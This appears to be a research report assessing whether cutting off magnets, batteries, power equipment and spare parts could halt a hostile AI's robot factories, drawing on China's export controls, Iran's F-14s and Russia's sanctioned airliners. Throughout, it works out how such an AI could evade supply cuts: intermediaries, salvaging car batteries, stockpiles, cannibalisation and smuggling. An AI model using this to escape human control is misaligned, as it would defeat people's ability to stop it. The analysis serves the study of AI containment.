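The total shortfall was small. Lv and Howe put exports for the first half of 2025 at 22,319 tonnes, down 18.9% from a year earlier. The drop of about 5,200 tonnes is little more than one normal month of exports. For the whole of 2025, exports fell only 1.3%, according to Metalnomist's *China's rare earth magnet exports slip in 2025 as controls tighten* (2026). Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues conclude in a paper for the European Central Bank that the controls were too short-lived to affect the wider economy.

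### Ford's idle week

Ford's one-week plant closure in May is limited evidence of a forced stop. One of its suppliers had run out of magnets, but a Ford spokesperson said the company had already planned to close the plant for a week in the coming months and brought that closure forward. Ford Authority's *Ford Explorer Production Temporarily Paused Over Rare Earth Magnet Shortage* took this account from the New York Times. If the account is right, Ford may have lost few cars over the year.

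Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, described a worse shortage. On 13 June he called the company's magnet supply "hand-to-mouth", according to Bloomberg's *Ford CEO Says Rare Earth Supply Is 'Day to Day'* (2025). Later that month he said Ford had shut plants for three weeks because it couldn't get magnets, as quoted in Ford Authority's *Ford Plants Shut Down For Weeks Over Rare Earth Magnet Shortage* (2025). He didn't say which plants or whether the three weeks included the planned one. Magnets ran short in both accounts, but the amount of lost production is unclear.

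The supplier's shortage is better evidence of how long stocks last. It ran out of magnets in May, four to eight weeks after the controls began. If no magnets had been shipped to it since 4 April, its stock and any shipments already in transit lasted at most eight weeks. If it had still been sent an average share of China's exports, which were about half their normal level in April and a quarter in May, its own stock would have covered at most five weeks of normal use.

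Other firms had larger stocks. In April, officials, traders and car executives estimated that inventories would last three to six months, according to the Financial Times' *China's rare earths controls* (2025). In early June, statements by some German companies suggested their stocks would last only until the end of the month, about twelve weeks after the controls began. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports that Japan has kept large stocks since a rare-earth embargo in 2010, yet Suzuki was among the first carmakers to stop production. A single supplier can have very little stock even when the estimate for its whole industry or country is high.

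### What happened to robot makers

Tesla is the clearest case of a robot maker hampered by China's rare earth curbs. In *Elon Musk says Tesla will have 'thousands' of Optimus robots* (McKenna, 2025), Musk said the arms of Optimus need permanent magnets so that their motors won't overheat or break in a small space. Bloomberg's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) reported that exporters faced delays of weeks, but a Chinese export lawyer quoted by McKenna thought licences for shipments to the United States would take at least six months.

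Musk still expected to have thousands of Optimus robots by the end of 2025. The robot did not enter production until August 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *The US Cannot Break China's Grip On Robotics*. The magnet shortage probably explains only a small part of that delay, since exports had recovered by July 2025 and Tesla had many other problems to solve.

The controls did little to stop the growth of the humanoid industry, partly because Chinese robot makers can buy magnets at home without an export licence. NDTV Profit cites an estimate that Chinese companies will sell around 50,000 humanoids in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Războiul roboților humanoizi*. To stop an AI with factories in China, the Chinese government would have to block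 domestic sales of magnets as well as exports.

Foreign robot makers still depend on Chinese licences. China announced broader rare earth controls in October 2025 but later suspended them. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. But the April 2025 licensing rules remain in force, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports. The Center on Global Energy Policy found that Chinese magnet shipments to the United States were 22% lower in the year to April 2026 than in the year before.

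Chinese officials can also use the licensing system to refuse a particular buyer without stopping sales to everyone else, because exporters have to declare who will use the goods before they ship them. The officials blacklisted twenty Japanese companies in February 2026. An AI could try to avoid such a block by buying through other firms.

### Doing without the magnets

Carmakers considered importing parts with the magnets already inside, because the controls on those were looser. Wood Mackenzie warned that this could raise costs, especially for American firms that had to pay tariffs, and might suit only producers with high profit margins. The 451,575 electric cars that the United States imported in 2025 contained roughly 450 to 900 tonnes of magnets, assuming one motor per car and an estimate of 1 to 2 kilograms per motor cited by the Center on Global Energy Policy. That is about a tenth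 of what the country usually imports from China as separate magnets. An AI could take magnets from finished goods like these, but it would have to remove them and design its motors around their shapes.

Some carmakers considered moving parts production to China, according to the Institute for Energy Research. This avoids exporting bare magnets but takes time to set up. Chou, of the Hudson Institute, argues that China uses its control of minerals to push carmakers into such moves. An American robot maker that did the same might be unable to import its robots, because the United States banned imports of Chinese humanoids in 2026. A hostile AI that moved production to China would also put its factories within reach of the government best able to stop its magnet supply.

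Engineers can also build motors without rare earths. Induction motors and switched-reluctance motors need no permanent magnets, and others use ferrite, a cheap magnetic ceramic. Tom's Hardware notes that these motors usually compromise on efficiency, size, power, precision or control. In October 2026, about 18 months after the first controls, the chipmaker TSMC was still asking its suppliers whether they could provide factory equipment with such motors.

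The compromise is harder in a robot's arm, where space is tight. A ferrite magnet's field is roughly a third as strong as a neodymium magnet's. Torque is roughly proportional to the field multiplied by the current, so a ferrite motor of the same size would need about three times the current to produce the same torque. Heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, so they would produce about nine times as much. A designer could instead use a larger motor, or a higher gear ratio and a slower joint. The robot would be heavier or less agile and might need a bigger battery, but it could still be good enough for a factory or warehouse.

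Carmakers also considered leaving out features that need magnets, such as adjustable seats and expensive speakers. A robot maker could leave out complex hands. With simple grippers, Optimus would need few of the 50 actuators in its hands. Denain and Rivière point out that good software has already enabled robots with simple grippers to do precise work.

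## Batteries and power equipment

A robot with simple grippers needs fewer magnets, but it still needs a battery. In the invented robot factory, battery packs ran out on day 30, sooner than anything except the position sensors. A humanoid's pack typically stores about 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh), enough for a few hours of work.

### From graphite to a finished pack

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes. The anode is usually a layer of graphite on copper foil, and the cathode is a layer of a lithium compound on aluminium foil. A liquid called the electrolyte carries lithium between them.

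For the anode, a plant either purifies mined graphite and shapes it into tiny spheres or makes synthetic graphite by baking petroleum coke. For the cathode, chemical plants refine lithium into lithium carbonate or hydroxide and usually combine it with a precursor, a powder that contains the other metals. A cell plant coats both materials onto foil, winds or stacks the layers, adds electrolyte and slowly charges the cell for the first time. A pack maker then connects the cells to a circuit board that protects them from overcharging, so battery packs also need chips.

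China leads at nearly every step of battery production. It produces about 80% of the world's natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), and has 97% of the capacity for making anode materials, according to pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026). The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* puts China's share of cell-making capacity at over 80%. China also produces almost all the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, a cheaper type without nickel or cobalt.

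A cell plant in Europe or America is therefore not an independent source of batteries. *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks* (IEA, 2026) tests supply chains by removing the largest supplier of each technology, much as the Ford study removed one site at a time. Factories elsewhere could in principle meet most demand outside China at the final stage, but every major supply chain had at least one step where they could meet less than a quarter of it. The IEA estimates that a one-month halt in exports from China's battery supply chain would cut electric car output elsewhere by $17 billion.

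### How long the stocks would last

The best stock figures are for lithium. *Large-Sample Lithium Carbonate Inventory Officially Launched* (2026), by SMM, a Shanghai firm that reports on metal markets, put China's stock of lithium carbonate at 137,260 tonnes in May 2026. SMM's *Supply Recovers but Gap Remains* (2026) put China's August supply, including imports, at 142,900 tonnes. If users consumed about that much a month, the stock would last 30 days. Downstream users, mainly the plants that make cathode material, held only 42,729 tonnes of the stock, which would last nine days.

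Figures from October lead to a similar estimate. Stocks fell by more than 9,000 tonnes in one week even though Chinese plants made 25,418 tonnes, according to SMM's *Supply-demand expectations diverge* (2026). Without that production, stocks would have fallen by over 34,000 tonnes. At that rate, May's stock would last about four weeks.

Other estimates of lithium stocks differ. Benchmark Source's *What is really going on with lithium inventory levels?* (2026) puts combined stocks of carbonate and hydroxide at 92,700 tonnes in August, or about 20 days' supply at most. But a private survey in September found much bigger stockpiles than the industry expected, according to The Straits Times' *Lithium plunges 25% in China on fears over battery demand growth* (2026). Public figures for stocks of graphite, cathode material and finished cells are much scarcer.

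Other battery materials might run out before lithium. Some Chinese cell makers lowered their production plans in September 2026 because materials such as copper foil were in short supply, according to SMM's *LFP alone carries growth banner* (2026). SMM's *Downstream Stocking Boosts Lithium Hexafluorophosphate Demand* (2026) reports that most makers of the lithium salt used in electrolyte were running at full capacity that month, and that some new production lines were starting up more slowly than planned. An AI with a year's supply of lithium and graphite could still run short of copper foil or electrolyte salt within weeks.

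### China's battery controls

China has required export licences for graphite since 2023. In December 2024 it added stricter reviews for graphite going to the United States. On 9 October 2025 it announced much broader controls, which would have required exporters to get licences for lithium-ion batteries, artificial graphite anodes, and the equipment and technology for making them (Lau, 2025, *China Suspends Export Controls On Lithium-batteries And Artificial Graphite Anode Materials*). China suspended these controls on 7 November, the day before they were due to take effect.

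In November 2026 China extended its suspension of stricter graphite reviews by two months, along with the suspension on rare earths, The Straits Times reports. The reviews are on hold until 27 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), but general licensing and a ban on sales to American military users remain in force.

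Battery makers have therefore faced nothing like the magnet shortage of 2025. Benchmark Source's price indices for natural graphite and finished anodes moved by less than 3% in the year to August 2026, which suggests that licensing alone has not caused a serious shortage. The suspended controls on equipment and technology could matter more to an AI outside China, because they would make it harder to build a replacement plant.

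### Building a cell plant

Outside China, a large cell plant usually takes two years or more to build. The IEA says most then need over five years to get close to their planned output. New producers scrap a lot of cells at first, and they can't compete until at least 90% are good. Tesla began making its own cells on a large scale only in 2023 and still buys most of its batteries from other companies.

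A robot maker could get enough batteries from a battery plant that performed very badly. The hypothetical factory needs only 73,000 kWh of batteries a year, which is less than 1% of the planned output of a 10 million kWh plant, a modest size for the car industry. An AI that didn't have to make a profit could also throw away half the cells, provided it had twice the materials. But its 30-day stock of packs would run out long before the plant made its first good cells.

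The AI might be able to buy an idle plant instead. The world had more than three times as much cell-making capacity as it needed in 2024, according to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*. China had built so much capacity that it suspended construction of new battery projects in September 2026, The Straits Times reports. But a plant bought before the cut would still need a supply of graphite and cathode material.

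### Why small producers are hard to cut off

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produces about 2 billion kWh of batteries a year, and they don't expect batteries to limit robot production. The table shows how much of that output different numbers of humanoids would need, assuming 2 kWh each.

| Humanoids made per year | Batteries needed (kWh) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 36,500 (the invented factory) | 73,000 | 0.004% |
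| 12 million (the rate in *AI 2027*) | 24 million | 1.2% |
| 100 million | 200 million | 10% |
| 1 billion | 2 billion | 100% |

Cutting off battery supplies would be a poor way to stop the invented factory, because the factory needs so few batteries. The average new electric car in the United States has a 90 kWh battery, according to the IEA, so the batteries from three cars a day would supply more than enough cells for 100 robots. The AI could buy the cars second-hand. To close off every source, people would have to control sales of cars, electric bicycles and power tools, whereas precision gears are in far fewer products.

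Some car batteries would not suit robots. Most electric cars use prismatic cells, which are flat, rigid boxes. A 48-volt robot needs about 15 LFP cells in series, and 15 typical prismatic car cells could weigh more than 20 kilograms. The small cylindrical cells in many Teslas would fit much better, but somebody would have to take the packs apart and test the cells.

The AI could also use sodium-ion batteries, which need no lithium. They are heavier for the same energy, and the hard carbon in their anodes comes largely from China. The IEA puts the capacity to make them at just over 1% of lithium-ion capacity, or about 40 million kWh a year, which is enough for 20 million humanoids.

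A much larger producer, making 100 million robots a year, couldn't rely on batteries from used cars. Each year it would need the batteries from more than two million American electric cars, or roughly 200,000 tonnes of graphite to make new batteries. Suppliers would notice orders of that size, and China could refuse to fill them. Withholding batteries could then stop production, unless the AI already controlled the graphite and chemical plants.

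### How cells age in storage

An AI could avoid much of this trouble by storing finished cells. A sixty-day supply of battery packs for the hypothetical factory would hold only 12,000 kWh, about as much as the batteries of 133 American electric cars.

Cells lose capacity in storage. The electrolyte reacts with the graphite and forms a film that traps lithium. As the film thickens, it slows the reaction, so in the simplest theory the loss grows with the square root of time. Heat speeds up ageing, and a high charge usually does too.

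Lam, Cui and colleagues (*A decade of insights*, 2025) stored 232 commercial cells of eight types at 24 to 85 °C, either half or fully charged, and tested some of them for more than 13 years. One Panasonic type, stored half charged at 24 °C, took 231 weeks (about 4.4 years) to lose 10% of its capacity.

That result is enough for a rough estimate of how a reserve would age. Suppose the percentage lost after *t* weeks is

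loss = *a* × *t*^*b*.

Under the square-root rule, *b* is 0.5, so a 10% loss at 231 weeks gives an *a* of 10/√231, or about 0.66. Lam and colleagues found that most cells didn't follow this rule closely, so the table also shows a steady loss, with *b* equal to 1.

| Time in storage at 24 °C, half charged | Capacity left, square-root rule | Capacity left, steady loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 98% |
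| 3 years | 92% | 93% |
| 5 years | 89% | 89% |

After five years, the AI could still build as many robots from its reserve as it could at the start, but a robot that would run for two hours on new cells would run for about 1 hour 47 minutes on the stored ones. To get the full two hours, the AI would need about 12% more cells.

Storage in a hot warehouse would increase the loss. Engineers often estimate the effect of heat with the Arrhenius law, in which *a* is proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*). Here *T* is the absolute temperature, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the activation energy, which sets how strongly heat affects the reaction. If *E* were 0.3 electronvolts (an invented value), storage at 45 °C would roughly double the loss, to about 10% in the first year under the square-root rule.

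The law is not very reliable over long periods. When Lam and colleagues applied it to their results at 45 and 60 °C, it predicted that the Panasonic cells would last 128 weeks at 24 °C instead of 231. They also found that identical cells could age quite differently. The weakest cell limits the others when cells are connected in series, so the AI would have to test old cells before using them. It would also have to recharge them occasionally, because they slowly lose charge in storage.

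### Transformers and gas turbines

Large transformers reduce the high voltage of the transmission grid to a level that factories and data centres can use. Manufacturers build most of them to order, and in 2025 American buyers commonly waited two to four years for one. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the large gas turbines that drive generators, and a buyer who ordered one in 2025 might not receive it until around the end of the decade. Smaller engines and turbines were usually available sooner.

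A factory uses up batteries every day, but it can use the same transformer for decades. Stopping deliveries of new transformers would limit a connected factory's growth, but it wouldn't affect output until one of the factory's own transformers failed.

Power equipment might not fail for a long time. Suppose a transformer has a 1% chance of failing in any year. A factory that depends on one transformer has about a 3% chance of losing it within three years. If it has two and can run on either, the chance of losing both in that time is about 0.1%, assuming failures are independent and nobody replaces the first. Gas turbines need more maintenance, because their hottest parts wear out after a few years of continuous running. They also need fuel, which people could cut off much sooner.

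American utilities keep some spare transformers and share others through companies such as Grid Assurance, which stores them for its members. If supplies were cut off, these spares would help people restore their own grid, but the owners could refuse to lend one to the AI. The AI would need its own spare, which would last many years in storage if its insulation stayed dry.

People could disconnect the factory from the grid, so the AI might want solar panels. Buying them after a cut would be difficult, since China has 95% of the capacity to make the silicon wafers inside them, according to pv magazine Australia. Running the factory on solar power would also take far more batteries than the robots need. A factory that draws 10 megawatts would need 160,000 kWh of storage to run for 16 hours without sun, as much as 80,000 humanoids carry. A one-gigawatt data centre would need 16 million kWh,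 almost 1% of the world's annual battery output. An AI that bought its panels and batteries before the cut could keep its computers running, but one that waited would struggle to get that much storage from used cars.

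## How long installed machines keep running without spare parts

A transformer can run for decades without a new part, but a robot's joints wear out and its battery ages. If an AI couldn't get spares, its machines would eventually stop. How soon would depend on how often parts fail, how many spares the AI holds, and whether it cannibalises some machines, taking their working parts to keep others running.

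### A fleet with no new parts

Suppose a machine has *n* critical parts and stops when any one of them fails. The parts fail independently, at constant yearly rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on up to λₙ. If the owner has no spares and leaves broken machines as they are, a machine lasts only as long as all its parts do. A fleet that starts with *N*₀ machines then has

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)*t*)

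still working after *t* years. It shrinks at the sum of the failure rates.

Most of the parts in a broken machine still work, though. With perfect cannibalisation, mechanics move them to wherever they are needed, and the number of working machines equals the number of surviving copies of the scarcest part. The fleet then shrinks only at the rate of the part that fails most often, λₘₐₓ:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × e^(−λₘₐₓ*t*).

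The half-life, or the time until half the machines have stopped, is ln 2 divided by the rate of decline. If a machine has five critical parts and each fails at a rate of 10% a year, the half-life is ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years. Cannibalising stopped machines for parts raises it to ln 2 / 0.1, or about 6.9 years.

Stockpiling spare parts would delay the decline. A fleet of 1,000 such machines uses about 100 of each part a year, so 200 of each would keep the whole fleet running for two years.

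| Years after the cut | Still working, no cannibalisation | With cannibalisation | With cannibalisation and 200 spares of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 82% | 100% |
| 5 | 8% | 61% | 74% |
| 10 | 1% | 37% | 45% |

If the owner had 200 spares for each of four parts but none for the fifth, the fleet would start to shrink at once, just as the hypothetical robot factory stopped when it ran out of sensors.

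Real fleets don't fit these assumptions. Parts of the same age often wear out at about the same time, so a fleet can run well for years and then fail quickly. Cannibalisation also takes extra work, because somebody has to remove each part from one machine before fitting it to another, and doing so may damage the part. But many parts wear only when a machine is running, so an owner can make a fleet last longer by using it less.

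### Iran's F-14s

Iran, then an American ally, ordered 80 F-14 fighters in the 1970s. The order included spare parts and replacement engines for ten years, according to The Space Review. After the 1979 revolution, the Americans stopped supplying parts and their technicians left. Iraq invaded Iran the following year.

Iran first tried to keep about 60 of the fighters working, but had to settle for 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats*. If about 60 were working in 1980, the half-life of the working fleet was a little under five years. But The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* counts eight lost during the war, including one whose crew reportedly defected. If Iran lost all eight by 1986 and could otherwise have kept them flying, the half-life from wear alone was about seven years.

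These numbers are uncertain. American estimates of the working fleet were lower, at 15 to 20 aircraft and sometimes fewer than 10, but Iran flew 25 over Tehran in February 1985.

The causes of the decline are disputed too. Air & Space Magazine attributes it to heavy flying and a shortage of qualified mechanics, and says the usual explanation, a lack of spare parts, is mistaken. Farzin Nadimi, an analyst at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, told Michigan Public (2026) that Iran had large stockpiles of parts but "burned through them very quickly". Both could be right. The spares were presumably meant to last ten years of peacetime flying, and if the war tripled the hours flown, they would have lasted little more than three years.

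Nadimi adds that Iran ran out of Phoenix missiles, the F-14's main long-range weapon. An AI with armed drones could also run out of ammunition, which would make even working drones much less dangerous.

The decline slowed greatly after the 1980s. In June 2025 Iran still had roughly four dozen F-14s, about a dozen of them usually active, according to Trench Art's *Iran Worked Hard to Keep Its F-14s*. Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why* gives a lower figure of up to ten in early 2024, and it was unclear how many of those could fly.

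By then Iran had found other sources of parts. The United States sold it some in the 1980s, during the Iran-Contra affair, and Jalopnik says that arms dealers later bought surplus parts directly from the US government and resold them to Iran. When the United States retired its F-14s in 2006, it had many shredded to prevent such resales. Task & Purpose says Iran also kept its fighters flying by cannibalising others and improvising parts locally. None of these accounts estimates how many aircraft each method kept flying. The three dozen idle fighters suggest that cannibalisation was important, but some may only have been waiting for a part.

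### Russia's Western airliners

Russian airlines mostly fly Airbus and Boeing jets. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned sales of aircraft parts to Russia, and both manufacturers stopped supporting the fleet. Many people expected the airlines to ground much of it.

Russian airlines were operating 467 Airbus and Boeing jets a year later, down from 544 (Philip, 2023, *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts*). On 30 April 2026 they still had 460 in service, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Dnes.bg's *Как руските авиокомпании заобикалят санкциите, за да продължат да летят*. All three counts come from the analytics firm Cirium.

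| Working fleet | Start | End | Average decline per year | Half-life at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian F-14s, 1980–1986 | 60 | 25 | 15% | 5 years |
| Iranian F-14s, 1986–2025 | 25 | 12 | 2% | 37 years |
| Russian Airbus and Boeing jets, 2022–2023 | 544 | 467 | 15% | 5 years |
| Russian Airbus and Boeing jets, 2023–2026 | 467 | 460 | 0.5% | Over 100 years |

The fall in the first year may have little to do with spare parts. Western countries seized 80 planes from Russian airlines, according to a headline on the Czech news site that published *Bezzubé sankce. Rusům se stále daří držet boeingy i airbusy ve vzduchu*. If most of those were Airbus and Boeing jets, the seizures would account for nearly the whole drop of 77.

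Other figures show more strain. In June 2026 the newspaper Kommersant found that 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines were out of service, mainly because of prolonged maintenance, according to Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026). Airlines normally have about 10% of their planes in maintenance in summer, so roughly 63 more than usual were idle, or 9% of the combined fleet. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reports that by October the Russian government was asking Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance included.

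The shortages affect some airlines much more than others. The state-owned Aeroflot group had only 37 of 349 aircraft out of service, and all 42 Boeing 737s at its low-cost airline Pobeda were flying. The charter airline Azur Air could fly only six of its 23 aircraft after the regulator found serious engine problems, according to CargoForwarder Global's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026).

### One bad engine

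When failures aren't independent, many machines can stop at once. In November 2024, 31 of the airline S7's 39 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were grounded (The Moscow Times, 2024). The engine's maker had found a flaw in the metal of certain parts and told airlines to remove and inspect them early. Airlines elsewhere had the same trouble, and at the peak in 2025, 648 aircraft worldwide were waiting for repairs to this family of engines, according to Emerton's *Single aisle aircraft engines MRO* (2026). Sanctions didn't cause the flaw, but they kept S7 from using the repair shops that could deal with it.

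Cannibalising other aircraft helps little in such a case, because they have the same suspect engines. An AI that built a million robots to one design would run a similar risk. If their gearboxes wore out after two years instead of ten, most of the robots could fail within months of each other.

### Cannibalisation, smuggling and repair

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) estimates that cannibalisation had probably involved 25 to 30% of Russia's fleet by 2023, but says there are no precise data. CargoForwarder Global claims that most Russian fleets survive only because airlines strip some aircraft for parts. The Cirium counts make that claim hard to believe for the years after 2023. Cannibalisation can slow a fleet's decline but can't stop it, as Philip also points out, because the donor aircraft end up grounded. A fleet that hardly shrinks for three years must be getting parts or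 repairs from somewhere else.

Smugglers supplied Russia with many aircraft parts. About €1 billion of Airbus and Boeing parts reached the country between February 2022 and September 2024, in some 4,000 shipments from more than 360 companies, according to customs records cited in BlackSeaNews' *Russia's Circumvention of Sanctions to Sustain Civil Aviation in 2025*. In one deal described by Dnes.bg, an Indian trading firm paid about $17 million for two used engines stored in Canada and sold them to a Russian airline within two months for about $24 million, although the contracts banned resale to Russia.

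JBizNews' *Russia's Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions* quotes a consultant's estimate that up to 50 complete engines a year reach Russian airlines. If that is right, and the 460 Western jets have two engines each, smugglers could replace about 5% of the engines every year, enough to offset a 5% failure rate.

Russian airlines also learned to do more of the maintenance themselves. Aeroflot received approval in 2025 to repair engines it previously had to send abroad. An expert quoted by iDNES.cz says the number of aircraft engineers in Russia has grown by at least 30%. Aeroflot's maintenance costs rose 19% in 2025.

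Forecasts for the fleet differ. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service (2026), which has an interest in showing that sanctions work, reports that the head of Russia's aviation regulator gave a most pessimistic scenario in which airlines retire 109 foreign aircraft by 2030 because they can't fully service them. If all 109 were Airbus or Boeing jets, the fleet would shrink by about a quarter. But an analyst quoted by iDNES.cz doesn't see how sanctions could cripple Russian aviation in the next decade.

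A hostile AI might keep its machines running longer than an airline would, because it could tolerate more accidents. Russia has already accepted some extra risk. Foreign aircraft accounted for about 60% of its aviation incidents in the first eight months of 2023, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe, and their share had never exceeded 40% before. But the AI might find parts harder to get than Russia did, because many countries were willing to trade with Russia and far fewer might sell to an AI that threatened everyone.

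### Chip tools, factory robots and machine tools

The machines in a chip plant need maintenance much more often than a transformer does. Some use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch patterns into wafers. The plasma also wears away rings and liners inside the machine, which technicians often have to replace within weeks or months. Vacuum pumps, seals and filters wear out too. Makers of the most advanced machines often station their own engineers at a customer's plant.

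A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, so production stops if every tool for one step breaks down. Large plants usually have several tools of each kind and could strip some for parts to keep the others running, though output would fall. An AI could also stockpile parts that wear out, such as rings and seals, but it would need a person or robot able to fit them and readjust the machine.

Two Chinese memory-chip makers lost American service under export controls. American toolmakers withdrew their staff from Fujian Jinhua in 2018, before its plant had reached mass production, and the project stalled. When they withdrew staff from YMTC in 2022, it already had working production lines and kept making chips. YMTC could still buy from Chinese and some other non-American suppliers, so its experience doesn't show how long a plant would last with no outside help. Still, the contrast suggests that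 an AI would do better with a plant already in operation than with one it was still trying to start.

Ordinary factory robots need less. A typical robotic arm needs fresh gearbox grease every few years and new backup batteries somewhat more often, and many arms work for a decade or longer. Machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes, can last for decades, but their cutting edges may wear out after less than an hour of cutting. A workshop could therefore have working machines but be unable to use them for lack of cutting edges. Since cutting edges are small and keep well, an AI could store several years' supply in little space.

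### Humanoid robots

Humanoids are harder to judge, because Lee mentions an elbow motor failing after a week only as an illustration. He says repairability is one of the things he would watch over the next few years. A manufacturer's figure for the life of one motor or gearbox would also be a poor guide to how long the whole robot lasts, because a humanoid has so many of them.

Suppose each of the 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus lasts 20,000 hours on average (an invented value) and fails at a constant rate, and the robot stops when any one of them fails. The average time until a robot's first failure is then 20,000 / 28, or about 714 hours, which is 30 days of work around the clock. Half the robots would stop within three weeks if there were no spares and no parts were taken from stopped robots. If every working actuator in a stopped robot could be reused, half the robots would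 still be working after 19 months.

Interchangeable parts also keep a fleet running much longer. In Lee's example, suppose the elbow motor lasts a week on average and no other motor ever fails. If the elbow needs a special motor, cannibalisation can't help, and half the robots stop within five days. If all 28 joints use the same motor, each donor can supply 28 replacements, and half the robots are still running after about 19 weeks. Real humanoids are probably in between, since a knee needs a much stronger motor than a wrist.

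In his conversation with Cotra, Lee accepts that poor reliability matters less if an AI needs only a few robots. He says an AI that could manage with a thousand humanoid bodies could use robots that broke down every week and constantly repair or replace them. After supplies were cut, it would need a reserve to keep doing that. If each breakdown used up one motor, a thousand robots would need about 52,000 motors a year. Lee also thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, such as with bigger knobs. These robots would also have fewer parts that could fail, because their hands would be simpler.

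### After the production line stops

If the invented robot factory had been making 100 robots a day for a year before the cut, and all of them still worked, the AI would have 38,600 robots by day 21, when the sensors ran out. Suppose it needs at least 10,000. The table shows how long the fleet would take to fall below that number after production stopped, without spares.

| Type of robot | Without cannibalisation | With perfect cannibalisation |
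|---|---|---|
| Five critical parts, each failing at 10% a year | 2.7 years | 13.5 years |
| 28 actuators, each lasting 20,000 hours on average, running nonstop | 40 days | 3.1 years |

The AI could extend these times by using its remaining parts for repairs instead of new robots. The factory's 42,000 position sensors are enough for only 2,100 more robots. But the 36,500 robots it made before the cut contain 730,000 sensors, and if 1% of those failed each year, the same 42,000 would last almost six years as spares.

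Withholding spare parts could therefore take years to disable even moderately reliable robots. Unless the AI had its own power supply, cutting off electricity would work much faster, because a humanoid's battery lasts only a few hours.

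## How a cut spreads, and how producers find ways round it

People can switch off a factory's electricity directly, but most of its other inputs reach it through a chain of suppliers. A cut several steps up the chain can stop a factory that has never dealt with the firm that lost its supplies. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Japanese carmakers' plants in the United States lost more than half their output within two months. Producers have also survived losses that their enemies expected to cripple them. In 1943 American bombers badly damaged the plants that made about half of Germany's ball bearings, but German arms production kept growing.

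### From one supplier to the next

Suppose people cut off a chemical that the invented robot factory never buys. A resin maker uses the chemical, a circuit-board maker uses the resin, and the factory's sensor maker uses the boards. Each firm keeps going until its own stock runs out, so the delays add up. If *T*ᵢ is the day on which firm *i* stops, and *s*ᵢⱼ is its days of cover (including pipeline stock) of what it buys from firm *j*, then

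*T*ᵢ = the smallest value of (*T*ⱼ + *s*ᵢⱼ) among the inputs it cannot do without.

For the firm that people cut off, *T*ⱼ is zero. If the resin maker has 10 days of the chemical, the board maker 14 days of resin and the sensor maker 20 days of boards, the sensor maker stops on day 44. The robot factory has 21 days of sensors, so it stops on day 65. But if its battery maker also needs the chemical and has only five days' worth, the factory runs out of batteries on day 35.

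A cut far up the chain therefore takes longer to work, though it may stop many more factories. It can also fail if it ends too soon. The table, which leaves out transport times, shows what happens when a supplier closes for 60 days and then reopens at its old rate.

| Days of cover at each firm | First customer idle for | Its customer idle for | The next customer idle for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 53 days | 46 days | 39 days |
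| 21 | 39 days | 18 days | No time |
| 60 | No time | No time | No time |

The economist Stéphane Hallegatte extended this calculation to whole economies, using input-output tables like Binder's. In his model, each industry holds a stock of every input and orders enough to replace what it uses and refill the stock. Suppliers that can't fill all their orders ration their customers. An industry's output starts to fall before its average stock reaches zero, because some firms hold less than the average and run out sooner. In *Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity in the Assessment of the Economic Costs of Natural Disasters* (2014), Hallegatte applied the model to Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina. Shortages caused large losses in the first year and few after that.

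The results of models like this depend heavily on which inputs the modellers treat as essential. A steelworks buys iron ore, power and restaurant meals, but it can make steel for a long time without the meals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues asked industry analysts which inputs each industry needed, and let production in their model continue without the others. They forecast that British output would fall by 21.5% in the second quarter of 2020, and the official figure was about 22%. A model that treated every purchase as essential would have predicted a much larger fall. People planning a cut could likewise overestimate its effect if they assumed that an AI's factories need everything they buy.

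### The 2011 earthquake, seen from America

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 closed plants in north-east Japan without warning. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, used confidential US census and customs records to measure the effect on the American subsidiaries of Japanese firms. These subsidiaries got 70% of their imported inputs from Japan, compared with 3.5% for a group of other multinationals, adjusted to match them in size and industry.

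Monthly output figures weren't available for most of the firms, so Boehm and colleagues used the firms' exports to Canada and Mexico to estimate output. At the Japanese subsidiaries, these exports fell by 53% in May, about as much as imports of parts did. Production figures for the car industry support the estimate. Output at Japanese carmakers' North American plants was 59% below trend in May and close to trend again in September.

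Stocks did little to delay the fall. Japanese multinationals held a little over three weeks of materials on average, according to census data for 2007. Goods at sea gave them some extra time, because imports from Japan did not drop sharply until April.

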